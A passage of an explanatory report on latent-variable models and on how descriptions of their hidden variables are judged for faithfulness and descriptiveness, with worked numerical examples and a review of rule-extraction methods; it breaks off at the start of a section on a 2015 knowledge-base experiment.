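# Describing latent variables in probabilistic models: faithful and descriptive representations

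## What is a latent-variable model, and why do its hidden variables need describing?

A latent-variable model is a statistical model that explains observed data using unmeasured quantities, called latent variables. The observed data might be the words of a document, the stars a viewer gave a film, or the answers on a questionnaire. The model's builder includes latent variables on the assumption that a few of them underlie many observations, as a handful of subjects might underlie thousands of newspaper articles. Fitting the model to data gives each latent variable a value, or a distribution over possible values, but no name. Someone who wants to know what the third factor of a film recommender stands for has to work it out by other means.

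### A small example with numbers

Statisticians usually write x for the observed variables and z for the latent ones. Suppose a video service records only whether each viewer finished a certain three-hour film (x = 1) or gave up (x = 0). Suppose too that there are two kinds of viewer, z = 1 and z = 2, but the service cannot see which kind each viewer is. A model in which each observation comes from one of several hidden groups is called a mixture model.

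The model has two parts. The prior, p(z), is the share of each kind of viewer before any viewing data come in, say 0.6 and 0.4. The likelihood, p(x | z), is the probability of the observation given the kind. For example, viewers of kind 1 finish the film with probability 0.2, and viewers of kind 2 with probability 0.9. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the joint distribution, p(x, z), which is the probability of each combination of kind and observation.

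| | Finished (x = 1) | Gave up (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Kind 2 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Sum over kinds, p(x) | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The bottom row is the marginal distribution p(x). The service can check only this row against its records, which include how many people finished but not their kinds. The posterior p(z | x) is the probability that a viewer belongs to the hidden kind z given the observation x, and it equals a cell divided by its column sum. A viewer who finished belongs to kind 2 with probability 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. For a viewer who gave up, the probability is 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08.

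In practice the modeller has to estimate values like the 0.6 and the 0.9, using richer data than a single yes or no. Chen (2025), in *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI*, works through the version in which x is a continuous measurement, such as minutes watched, and each hidden group has its own bell curve (a Gaussian mixture). The usual way to fit this model is expectation–maximization, which starts from a guess at the parameters and computes every viewer's posterior under that guess. It then re-estimates the share, mean and spread of each group, counting each viewer towards each group in proportion to the posterior, and repeats both steps. No round can make the data less probable under the model, but the procedure may settle on a solution that is only locally optimal.

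An analyst who sees the 0.9 might call kind 2 "cinephiles", but "people with free evenings" or "people who fall asleep with the television on" would fit the table equally well. Even the labels 1 and 2 are arbitrary, since the bottom row would still be 0.48 and 0.52 if they were swapped throughout.

### Four families of models

**Factor analysis** treats a list of measurements as a weighted sum of a few latent factors plus noise. *Interpreting Latent Variables in Factor Models via Convex Optimization* (Taeb and Chandrasekaran, 2018) describes it as perhaps the most widely used latent-variable technique in practice. The paper writes the model as y = Bζ + ε, where y holds the observed measurements, ζ holds a much smaller number of factors, and the table B gives the effect of each factor on each measurement. The factors and the noise ε both follow normal distributions. The noise in each measurement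 is independent of the noise in the others, so any correlation between measurements must come from the factors. Probabilistic principal component analysis is a closely related model that also requires the noise to be equally strong in all measurements.

**Matrix factorization** fills in a mostly empty table, typically one with a row for each user and a column for each product. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, give each film a vector of some 20 to 100 numbers and each user a vector of the same length. The estimated rating is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Training looks for the vectors that minimise the squared error on known ratings plus a penalty on the vectors' squared lengths, which guards against overfitting. For yes-or-no data, the sigmoid function, 1 / (1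 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score s into a number between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 5 becomes 0.993. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender of this kind on Amazon fashion data, with 20 numbers for each user and each item. Such training produces one best vector for each row and column and no posterior, but the coordinates are still latent because nobody observed them.

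**Latent Dirichlet allocation** (LDA) is the standard topic model for text. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) defines each topic as a probability distribution over the vocabulary and gives each document its own mixture of topics, θ, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one). To generate a word, the model draws a topic from θ and then a word from that topic. If a document is 70% topic A and 30% topic B, and "orbit" has probability 0.02 under A and 0.001 under B, the chance of "orbit" at any position is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143, and an observed "orbit" came from A with probability of about 0.98. This works like the viewer example, except that every word gets its own hidden group, whereas a simple mixture would assign the whole document to one. Researchers approximate the posterior because it can't feasibly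 be computed exactly. With 10 topics, a document of 100 words has 10¹⁰⁰ possible assignments of topics to words.

**The variational autoencoder** puts neural networks where the other three have tables of weights. Chen describes its two halves. A decoder network takes a latent vector z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and produces a distribution over data such as images. An encoder network takes a data point x and produces the mean and variance of an approximate posterior q(z | x). Training adjusts both networks to maximise

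E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where the first term, an average over draws from q, rewards accurate reconstruction of x. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions coincide, and it keeps the approximate posterior near the prior. A factor in factor analysis at least has a column of B that a person can read down. The effect of one coordinate of z passes through several nonlinear layers and may differ from one starting point to the next, so there is no such column to read.

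### Why the learned numbers carry no names

Matrix factorization gives the plainest demonstration. A user with the vector (1, 2) and a film with the vector (3, 1) have a score of 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Rotating both vectors by about 53 degrees changes the user to (−1, 2) and the film to (1, 3), but the score is still −1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 5. If the same rotation applies to every user and every film, every score in the table stays the same. This is because RᵀR is the identity for any rotation matrix R, so (Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u·v. If the model passes each score through a sigmoid, the outputs also stay the same, because the sigmoid's only input is the score.

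However, the coordinates are hard to interpret. In the first version, the user likes factor 1, which contributes three of the five points. In the second, the user dislikes factor 1, which subtracts one point, and factor 2 contributes six. The explanation "recommended chiefly because of factor 1" is therefore true only of the first set of vectors, even though both sets define the same recommender.

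Other invertible transformations besides rotation also leave the fit unchanged. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) gives the general identity, ABᵀ = (AR)(R⁻¹Bᵀ), which holds for any invertible matrix R, including one that stretches some axes and shrinks others. Taeb and Chandrasekaran make the same point about factor analysis, where replacing the factors ζ with Wζ and B with BW⁻¹ leaves the fit unchanged for any invertible matrix W. They consider this a fundamental difficulty for anyone who wants to link the factors to measured quantities with a known meaning. They describe the factors as "purely mathematical objects" derived from the observed data, with no interpretation attached.

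The penalty that Koren and colleagues use removes some of this freedom. Doubling the user's first coordinate and halving the film's gives (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), which still score 5, but the sum of the squared lengths falls from 15 to 11.25, so the two versions have different penalties. The 53-degree turn leaves the sum at 15. *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) reports the same for recommenders trained on comparisons between items, where an added penalty term removes the freedom to rescale but not the freedom to rotate.

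The model's rotation may therefore be an accident of training. *Variational Inference of Dynamic Factor Models with Arbitrary Missing Data* (2022), which deals with factor models for time series, notes that the fitted solution centres on one particular rotation and that different starting values can lead to different ones. This hardly matters for forecasting. *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) makes a similar distinction: an analyst can ignore the invariance if they only want the completed table, but it may be a real obstacle if they want the factors themselves.

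A prior that treats directions unequally can fix the axes, and so can the orthogonality constraints of the singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix. LDA does not permit arbitrary rotation, because the entries of a topic must be non-negative and add up to one, though the numbering of its topics is still arbitrary. There are theorems on when such assumptions are enough to fix a latent variable. Rotation also preserves the lengths of vectors and the distances and angles between them, so two films that are close together before a rotation are still close together after it. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) accordingly advises analysts to interpret structural relationships rather than coordinate values.

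Fixing the axes does not name them. Blei and Lafferty fitted a 50-topic LDA model to the journal *Science* for the years 1980 to 2002, and one topic's most probable words were orbit, dust, jupiter, line, system, solar, gas, atmospheric, mars and field. Most readers will think of planetary science, but the model contains only the words and their probabilities, and "line" and "field" would fit equally well in a topic about something else. When Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced LDA, they explained in a footnote that they called the latent variables "topics" to exploit intuitions about text, and that they "make no epistemological claims" about these variables beyond their use in representing distributions over words.

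Koren and colleagues found something similar in film ratings from Netflix. They plotted films by their first two factors and found lowbrow comedies and horror at one end of the first axis, and serious drama and comedy with strong female leads at the other. The second axis ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. They write that the meaning is clear to someone familiar with the films, so viewers of the plot supply the meaning from their own knowledge. They also allow that other dimensions may be "completely uninterpretable". Seventeen years later, Alfasi and colleagues still start from the observation that the dimensions of ordinary matrix factorization rarely correspond to clear concepts.

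### What there is to describe, and for whom

A request to explain a latent-variable model can mean several things. It may mean saying what a single latent variable, such as a topic or a factor, stands for. The answer for a topic might be "planetary science", and the answer for a factor might be a list of the films at either end of its axis.

The reader may instead want a description of how the whole model behaves across all inputs. A set of if–then rules that reproduces most of the model's predictions is one such description, and it need not mention the latent variables. This is an advantage because a description that depends only on predictions stays the same when the latent coordinates rotate.

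Most customers of a film service would settle for an explanation of one prediction, namely why the service recommended a particular film to them. *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives the familiar example "recommended because you liked action movies", and says such explanations become natural once a designer has tied the factors to known attributes such as genre.

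A good answer to one of these requests is often a poor answer to another. Alfasi and colleagues point out that methods for explaining individual predictions typically do not clarify the meaning of the latent space. Conversely, knowing that factor 2 separates quirky films from mainstream ones does not explain a particular score of 5 unless one also knows where the user and the film lie on that factor and how much the other factors contributed.

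People also need these descriptions for different reasons. An engineer who can interpret a model may notice that it relies on something it should not, and Alfasi and colleagues list debugging, failure analysis and bias detection among the tasks that opaque factors make harder. A user or auditor has to decide how far to trust a recommendation without being able to inspect the calculations behind it. A scientist may use the model only to learn about the data. Taeb and Chandrasekaran suggest that attaching meaning to a latent variable could reveal a phenomenon nobody had thought to look for, or indicate which new quantity to measure next.

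In *Towards Extracting Faithful and Descriptive Representations of Latent Variable Models* (2015), Sánchez, Rocktäschel and colleagues extracted logical rules and a Bayesian network from a matrix factorization model. Their reasons were the difficulty of debugging and the risk of losing users' trust. The title also gives two criteria for judging any such description. It is faithful if it matches what the model does and descriptive if it tells readers something in terms they understand.

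## What makes a description faithful, and what makes it descriptive?

A faithful description might have to match several things a model does. A topic model, for example, assigns probabilities to words, gives every document a share of each topic, and changes its word probabilities if someone changes those shares. Readers also tend to take a topic as a finding about the documents themselves. The label "baseball" can be right in one of these respects and wrong in another, so anyone who calls it faithful should say what it is faithful to.

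### Four things a description can match

Researchers usually judge a proxy model, a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the original, by comparing its predictions with the original's. Sánchez and colleagues treated the predictions of their matrix factorization model as true facts and scored the rules and the Bayesian network against them. The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which the proxy and the original give the same answer. Gusmão, Correia and colleagues (2018) call this share fidelity in *Interpreting Embedding Models of Knowledge Bases*, where they extract rules from a model that fills gaps in a database of facts.

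The agreement rate does not account for confidence. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 0.9 probability of finishing a film and the proxy gives 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, both answers are "yes", so they agree. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities themselves, and here it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If the model gave 0.51 and the proxy 0.49, their answers would differ, but the divergence would be only about 0.0008. The agreement rate is therefore more useful to someone who acts on the yes or no, and the average divergence over many inputs is more useful to someone who uses the probabilities.

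A description may instead concern the values that a latent variable takes. Calling a topic "baseball" implies that its share is high in documents about baseball and low in the rest. Testing this requires turning the description into numbers, for example by marking each document 1 if the label fits and 0 if it does not. These numbers can then be compared with the values the model inferred, using the average error or the correlation. If a factor takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on three films and the description predicts 10, 20 and 30, the errors are large but the correlation is 1. Correlation is often fairer because the scale of many latent variables is arbitrary. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) adopt this standard for single units of a neural network in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They consider an explanation good if it tells a person which inputs make the unit respond strongly and which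 do not.

Descriptions of effects predict what happens to the output when someone changes the latent variable. One measure of the match is explanation infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed for input features and which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write as

E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

Here x is the input, s is the model's score, I is a random change to the input, and φ is the explanation's list of weights. The product φ·I is the drop in score that the explanation predicts, and the square brackets hold the actual drop. The formula also works with a latent vector in place of x. For example, the user (1, 2) and the film (3, 1) from the previous section have a score of 5. The description "each unit of the user's factor 1 is worth three points" predicts that lowering factor 1 from 1 to 0 will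 lower the score by three points, and the score does fall from 5 to 2. After the sigmoid converts the score to a probability, a unit of factor 1 no longer has a fixed effect. The step from 1 to 0 lowers the probability by 0.11, and the step from 0 to −1 lowers it by 0.61.

The last possible standard is the real-world process that produced the data. A psychologist who names a questionnaire factor "anxiety" usually means that anxiety helped cause the answers, and no calculation on the model alone can confirm this. Real data don't come with a list of true features to check the latents against, so researchers sometimes make the data themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial data from 16,384 known features, pairs each learned latent with the feature it matches best, and counts how often the latent is active when the feature is.

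### How one match can hold while another fails

The rotated recommender from the previous section is the simplest case. A description of factor 1 based on the original recommender is wrong about the factor's values in the rotated one, even though both make the same predictions.

A description can also be right about a latent's values and wrong about its effects. Suppose every film's third coordinate rises exactly with its release year, but every user's third coordinate is zero. "Release year" then describes the values perfectly, although the coordinate adds nothing to any score and the recommender does not favour new films. In its review of earlier work, *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that exists in a representation and information the model uses.

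*Sparse Encoding for More-Interpretable Feature-Selecting Representations in Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Chang, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposite failure in Poisson matrix factorization, a version of matrix factorization for tables of counts, such as the diagnoses in patients' insurance claims. The fitted model includes a table showing which counts each factor raises. Researchers often mistake it for a list of the counts that determine each factor. Suppose there is no noise, factor 1 raises the counts of diagnoses A and B equally, and factor 2 raises only B. Then A = factor 1 and B = factor 1 + factor 2, so factor 2 = B − A. A patient with three A's and five B's has a factor 2 of 2, and a patient with five of each has a factor 2 of 0. Factor 2 raises B, but it measures how far B exceeds A rather than B itself.

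Chang and colleagues also fitted the ordinary model to 50,000 rows of pure random counts and found apparent structure in the fitted table. A careful description of that table would be faithful to the model but would not match anything in the process that made the data. Such a mismatch can be useful to someone looking for faults in a model. For example, one rule that Sánchez and colleagues extracted links "move to" with geographical containment. The rule is false about the world, but they value it because it exposes an error in the model.

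People who explain single predictions with Shapley values also disagree about whether to be faithful to the model or to the data. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the credit for a prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added. Suppose the model's output is x₁, and a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁ in the data. Both features average 0, and both are 1 for the prediction being explained. If an analyst sets the features' values directly, changing x₂ has no effect on the output, so x₁ gets all the credit. An analyst who only observes that x₂ is 1 can infer that x₁ is also 1, and each feature then gets half the credit.

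*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes forcing as true to the model and observing as true to the data, and argues that neither is right in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) records the dispute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend forcing for almost all purposes because observing confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that forcing tests the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, which can give implausibly large credit to correlated features. But even observing describes the model's behavior on realistic inputs, and is not evidence of what caused the data.

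Measures of faithfulness can conflict even when they are all based on effects on the model's output. Suppose a classifier gives an article a 0.9 probability of being about baseball if it contains "inning" or "pitcher", and 0.1 otherwise. An article contains both words, but the explanation lists only "inning". Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the listed words. Deleting "inning" leaves the probability at 0.9, so the explanation scores zero, the same as if it had listed an irrelevant word. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else. Keeping only "inning" also leaves the probability at 0.9, so the explanation is perfect on this measure.

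Shanklin and colleagues show that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. They do not think any of the three is the correct measure. On their account, faithfulness makes the model's behaviour the standard but does not specify what an explanation means or which comparisons should test it. The setting has to supply these details. In the United States, for example, a lender who refuses credit must give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", so the reasons must match the lender's model, not the applicant's true circumstances.

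Their analysis covers explanations of single predictions, but labels for latent variables are ambiguous in a similar way. The label "baseball" could mean that the documents in the topic are about baseball, or that documents about baseball are in the topic.

### Is the topic "baseball" or "sports"?

Suppose a topic covers 100 of 1,000 documents, meaning that its share of each of those 100 exceeds some threshold. The label "baseball" fits 60 documents, 57 of them covered by the topic. "Sports" fits 200, 98 of them covered by the topic. An empty description, which fits no documents, serves as a check on the measures.

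| | "Baseball" | "Sports" | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic documents that fit | 57 | 98 | 0 |
| Topic documents missed | 43 | 2 | 100 |
| Other documents that fit | 3 | 102 | 0 |
| Agreement | 95.4% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.49 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Agreement weights all errors equally. "Baseball" makes 46 errors, the empty description makes 100 and "sports" makes 104, so the empty description scores higher than "sports" even though it gives no information about the topic. Its score comes from the 900 documents outside the topic, all of which it classifies correctly. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns of the same effect in forecasting, where a model can be 99% accurate without detecting a single rare event.

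Precision and recall correspond to the two readings of the label. Precision is the share of documents fitting the label that are in the topic, 57 out of 60 for "baseball". Recall is the share of the topic's documents that fit the label, 57 out of 100. F1 combines them by dividing twice the number of hits by the sum of twice the hits and all the errors, which gives 114 / (114 + 3 + 43) = 0.71. F1 does not count documents that are outside the topic and do not fit the label, so the empty description gains nothing from them.

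Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of the topic's documents that fit the description and the share of other documents that do not. For "sports" these are 98/100 and 798/900, which average 0.93. The 100 topic documents together count as much as the 900 others, so missing one topic document lowers the score as much as wrongly including nine others. "Sports" misses only two topic documents, and its 102 false inclusions lower the score by only about 0.06.

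So "baseball" scores higher on F1 and "sports" scores higher on balanced accuracy. Much of this difference comes from how common the topic is. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) shows that F1 depends on the share of positive cases and uses a calibrated F1 that replaces the true share with one the analyst chooses. If the topic covered half of all documents and each label kept its hit and false-alarm rates, F1 would be 0.72 for "baseball" and 0.94 for "sports". The two labels have equal F1 when the topic covers about 13% of documents.

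The choice between the measures therefore depends on which error matters more. A historian who wants everything the topic covers may prefer "sports" and accept 102 irrelevant articles. "Baseball" leaves out 43 of the topic's articles, but it tells a reader more about what a typical one is about.

Oikarinen and colleagues propose two tests for measures of this sort. They start from a description known to be right, then randomly delete half of its positive labels (as if it were too specific) or add random ones until there are twice as many (as if it were too general). A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. On real units from vision and language models, accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of units after the deletions and 70% after the additions. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for nearly all units after the deletions but for only 54% after the additions, which fits its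 higher score for "sports". F1 and correlation fell noticeably for more than 93% of units in both tests.

Rarity explains most of the failures. A description with perfect recall and a precision of one half has an F1 of 0.67, however rare the topic is. But if the topic appears in only one document out of 1,000, the same description's balanced accuracy is just 0.0005 below a perfect score. This matters a good deal for the features of sparse autoencoders, because training encourages them to be active only rarely.

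Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units whose function they already knew, and correlation was the best at scoring the right descriptions above wrong ones. In the example above, correlation is higher for "baseball" (0.72) than for "sports" (0.65), as F1 is. The tests give good reason not to rely on accuracy or balanced accuracy alone. But they can't settle how many missed documents should count as much as one false inclusion, because they only show whether a measure detects each kind of error.

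### What the reader gets

Size is the easiest aspect of a description's usefulness to measure. For rules, the common measures are the number of rules and the length of each. Gusmão and colleagues report both, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. On one of their datasets, an explanation had between two and three rules on average. On the other, it had between 51 and 159, depending on the method, although the average rule still chained together fewer than four relations. Each rule is easy to read, but few people would read 159 of them to understand one prediction. Size also doesn't account for the reader's background. Gusmão and colleagues note that an experienced statistician may find a very large regression model easy to understand.

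A more direct test is whether people can use the description to predict what the model will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a version called forward simulation, in which people see only an input and an explanation and have to guess the model's output. People need a description that is both correct and understandable to do well, so a bad result could mean the description is wrong or just hard to understand. One way to tell is to have a program apply the same description. If a program running a list of rules matches the model on 95% of documents and people using the list match it on 70%, the rules are accurate but people have trouble understanding them. If both match it on only 70%, the rules are inaccurate.

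Readers also need specificity, meaning that a description distinguishes one latent variable from the others. Suppose the topic model in the example has a hockey topic, which also covers 100 documents, and "sports" fits 95 of those. The F1 of "sports" is then 0.65 for the original topic and 0.63 for the hockey topic, so someone given only that label could not tell which topic it describes. "Baseball" has an F1 of at most 0.04 for the hockey topic.

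Sometimes the data make a specific description impossible. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) tests machine-written names for unlabelled variables, including some from a recording of a car on a straight road. The car's speed channels have a correlation of 1.00, and two of the three unlabelled ones received the same name. That name may be accurate for both channels, but it does not distinguish them.

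The word "descriptiveness" has another meaning in the literature. Mansbridge, Fierimonte and colleagues (2018), in *Improving latent variable descriptiveness with AutoGen*, use it for how much a latent variable encodes about its data. They work with variational autoencoders for sentences, whose decoders are often so powerful that they can produce good sentences without using the latent vector. Training then drives the KL term of the objective to zero, which means that the approximate posterior equals the prior for every sentence and the latent vector carries no information. Their method, AutoGen, in effect doubles the weight on reconstruction, and the objective becomes

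2E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

In a blind survey, 88% of responses favored AutoGen's reconstructions over those of an autoencoder with an established remedy for the same problem. The better reconstructions came with worse writing from scratch. People judged 50% of AutoGen's short sentences meaningful, compared with 76% of the other model's.

Mansbridge and colleagues point out that AutoGen does not force the latent variable to encode information in any particular way, such as by meaning. A vector that allows perfect reconstruction of a sentence may have no coordinate that anyone can name. Mansbridge and colleagues' kind of descriptiveness is still necessary for the kind that concerns readers, because a latent variable that the model does not use contains nothing to describe.

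*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists "descriptive" among the words others have used for faithfulness, citing Sánchez (2015) as an example. This report uses "descriptive" only for what a reader learns from a description.

### Plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A plausible explanation convinces people, and a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation for the forecast. If the explanation is plausible but false, the judge may rely on it, with legal consequences for the defendant, and they suggest this may be the worst case.

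A description that helps users isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words are unrelated to how the model makes its predictions.

They conclude that measuring an explanation's faithfulness should not involve human judgements of its quality. Anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The baseball example is consistent with this, even though someone had to decide which documents the label fits, because that person judges the documents without seeing the topic, and the comparison with the model is arithmetic. Asking people whether "baseball" is a good name for a list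 of words such as "inning" and "pitcher" would instead measure plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against using the correct answers to the model's task to score explanations, since an explanation should account for the model's mistakes too. An explanation that makes every prediction look sensible will fail when the model is wrong, which is when an engineer most needs it.

A description may also match the model and still be implausible. In an example from Gusmão and colleagues, their proxy and the original model both predicted that Hypatia of Alexandria was a scientist. The proxy based this on a rule that a person has the same profession as the cause of their death. Gusmão and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's internal structure makes no sense. They may be right, but a single matching answer is weak evidence, because a proxy can reach the model's answer in a different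 way.

Agreement on predictions is weaker than what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by faithfulness. Inferring matching reasons from matching predictions requires the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption behind much of the literature but do not defend it. They also expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because an approximation loses information, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no judgment. The measures above all come in degrees, though each covers only one possible standard.

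### Does a more faithful description have to be longer?

Sánchez and colleagues observe that there is a trade-off between fidelity and interpretability. A copy of the original model would reproduce its predictions perfectly and explain nothing, while a handful of rules is easy to read and misses much of what the model does. One can write the choice as an optimization problem: among the available descriptions d of a model M, find the one that minimises

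D(M, d) + λ · size(d).

D measures the mismatch between the model and the description, and λ is the penalty per unit of size. Suppose lists of 1, 5 and 40 rules have average KL divergences of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 from the model. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, the totals are 0.41, 0.20 and 0.45, so the five-rule list has the lowest total. With a penalty of 0.001 the 40-rule list is best, and with 0.1 the single rule is best. The choice of λ depends on how much the audience is willing to read, and the data don't determine it.

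*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework* (Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) uses an objective of this form for probabilistic models, measuring the mismatch with KL divergence and penalizing the proxy's complexity. *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback-Leibler Projections* (2018) applies the idea to single predictions by giving weight only to inputs near the one being explained.

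Both can fit a separate proxy to each of several draws from the posterior over the model's parameters, to show where the model is uncertain. Afrabandpey and colleagues did this with a network that classifies handwritten digits as 3s or 8s. Early in training, the upper loop of a digit counted as evidence for a 3 in some draws and for an 8 in another, a disagreement that a single average explanation would have hidden.

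Faithfulness trades off against brevity only in a limited sense. For a given model and set of possible descriptions, raising the size limit never makes the best available match worse, because every shorter description is still allowed. Whether it improves the match depends on the model. For example, a third rule cannot improve the match if two rules already reproduce the model exactly.

The descriptions people produce are seldom the best available, so a longer one may be worse than a shorter one. On the dataset with the many rules, one version of Gusmão and colleagues' method used about 51 rules per explanation and agreed with the model 77.0% of the time, while another used about 159 rules and agreed 75.6% of the time. But the longer explanations have a higher F1 score, 0.68 compared with 0.61, so whether there is a trade-off at all can depend on the measure.

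A better vocabulary can also improve the match with little or no increase in length. "Sports" fits 98 of the topic's documents and "baseball" fits 57, so at least 41 are about some other sport. Suppose 35 of these are about cricket, and only four documents on cricket lie outside the topic. "Baseball or cricket" then fits 99 documents, 92 of them in the topic. Agreement rises to 98.5%, F1 to 0.92 and balanced accuracy to 0.96, so the new label scores higher than both old ones on every combined measure. It is two words longer, but for a reader who knows the phrase, "bat-and-ball games" expresses much the same content as a single category.

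The method of fitting the proxy also matters. Afrabandpey and colleagues generated noisy data from a smooth curve and used decision trees limited to four levels. A tree fitted directly to the data followed the noise. When they first fitted a flexible model and then trained a tree of the same depth to imitate it, the tree came closer to the true curve. Deeper trees matched the flexible model more closely, as the trade-off would suggest.

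People often confuse this trade-off with the one between how well a model predicts and how easy it is to explain. In *The FacT*, Tao, Jia and colleagues (2019) argue that the tension between good recommendations and faithful explanations is "not necessarily inevitable". Their recommender uses readable rules to assign users and items to latent factors, so the rules are an exact account of where each factor came from. They report that it gave better recommendations on Amazon and Yelp reviews than the explainable systems they compared it with. Someone who can still choose the model can take this approach, but someone explaining a recommender already in use must work with its existing factors. Tao and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily craft rules for such factors afterwards.

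## Can logical rules or a Bayesian network stand in for the model?

An analyst can build a proxy for a finished model by feeding the model many inputs, recording its outputs and training a readable model to reproduce them. This is called the pedagogical approach, and it doesn't require looking inside the original model.

The decompositional approach translates the model's parts instead. Suppose a unit in a neural network has three yes-or-no inputs. It adds 2 for each "yes" and becomes active when the total exceeds 3. An analyst can replace the unit with the rule "active if at least two of the three are yes", do the same for every other unit, and chain the rules together. An eclectic method combines the two approaches, for example by using the network's weights to decide which inputs to try. Gusmão and colleagues take these terms from a 1995 survey of rule extraction by Andrews, Diederich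 and Tickle.

Decompositional rules for matrix factorization would refer to factors that have no names. Gusmão and colleagues ask whether it would make sense to tell someone that "dimension 28" determined a prediction. Pedagogical rules avoid this problem because they need not mention the factors.

### Craven and Shavlik's decision trees

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a neural network into a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. TREPAN replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers, then grows a tree to predict the network's answers.

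An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data as the tree grows. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets had 303 heart patients, and four rounds of even splits would leave about 19 in each branch. TREPAN therefore generates random patients who meet a branch's conditions and labels each with the network's prediction, until it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing the next split. It draws each feature separately from the values in the training data, so a generated patient may combine an age and a test result that rarely occur together.

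To choose where to add a question, TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach a branch by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 30% of inputs, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.03, so TREPAN adds a question there before it adds one to a branch that receives 5% of inputs with 50% disagreement, which scores 0.025. A question can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which lets a small tree express what would otherwise need several branches. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions.

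On four datasets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases, using 9 to 12 questions on average. They were also more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, though on one dataset the difference was not statistically significant. For recognising protein-coding DNA, the extracted tree had 10 questions, compared with 155 for a conventional tree. If every condition inside a question is counted separately, the extracted tree had 36 and the conventional tree still had 155. Craven and Shavlik used these counts because they found comprehensibility "problematic to measure".

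The published figures also show how many of the network's mistakes a tree reproduced. In one dataset, the task is to predict whether a stretch of DNA is a promoter, a region that starts the copying of a gene. The network was wrong on 9.4% of test cases, the tree was wrong on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. Because there are only two possible answers, either the network or the tree must be right whenever they disagree. So the tree was right and the network wrong on 5.65% of all test cases, and both were wrong on 3.75%. The tree therefore reproduced only 40% of the network's errors, despite agreeing with it on 85.7% of cases. On a dataset of votes in Congress, the same calculation shows that the tree reproduced 83% of the network's errors, so an engineer who wants to know why a network fails would learn much more from this second tree.

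### The 2015 experiment

Sánchez and colleagues applied the pedagogical approach to matrix factorization, and knew of no earlier attempt to extract readable knowledge from this family of models. Their model fills gaps in a knowledge base, a database of facts about people, places and organisations, by factorizing a table. *Relation Extraction with Matrix Factorization and Universal Schemas* (Riedel, Yao and McCallum, 2013) introduced the table's design. Each row is a pair of entities, such as Marie Curie and the University of Paris, and each column is either a relation from an existing database or a phrase found in text, such as "professor at". The model has a vector for each row and each column, and the sigmoid of their dot product is the probability that the relation holds for the pair.

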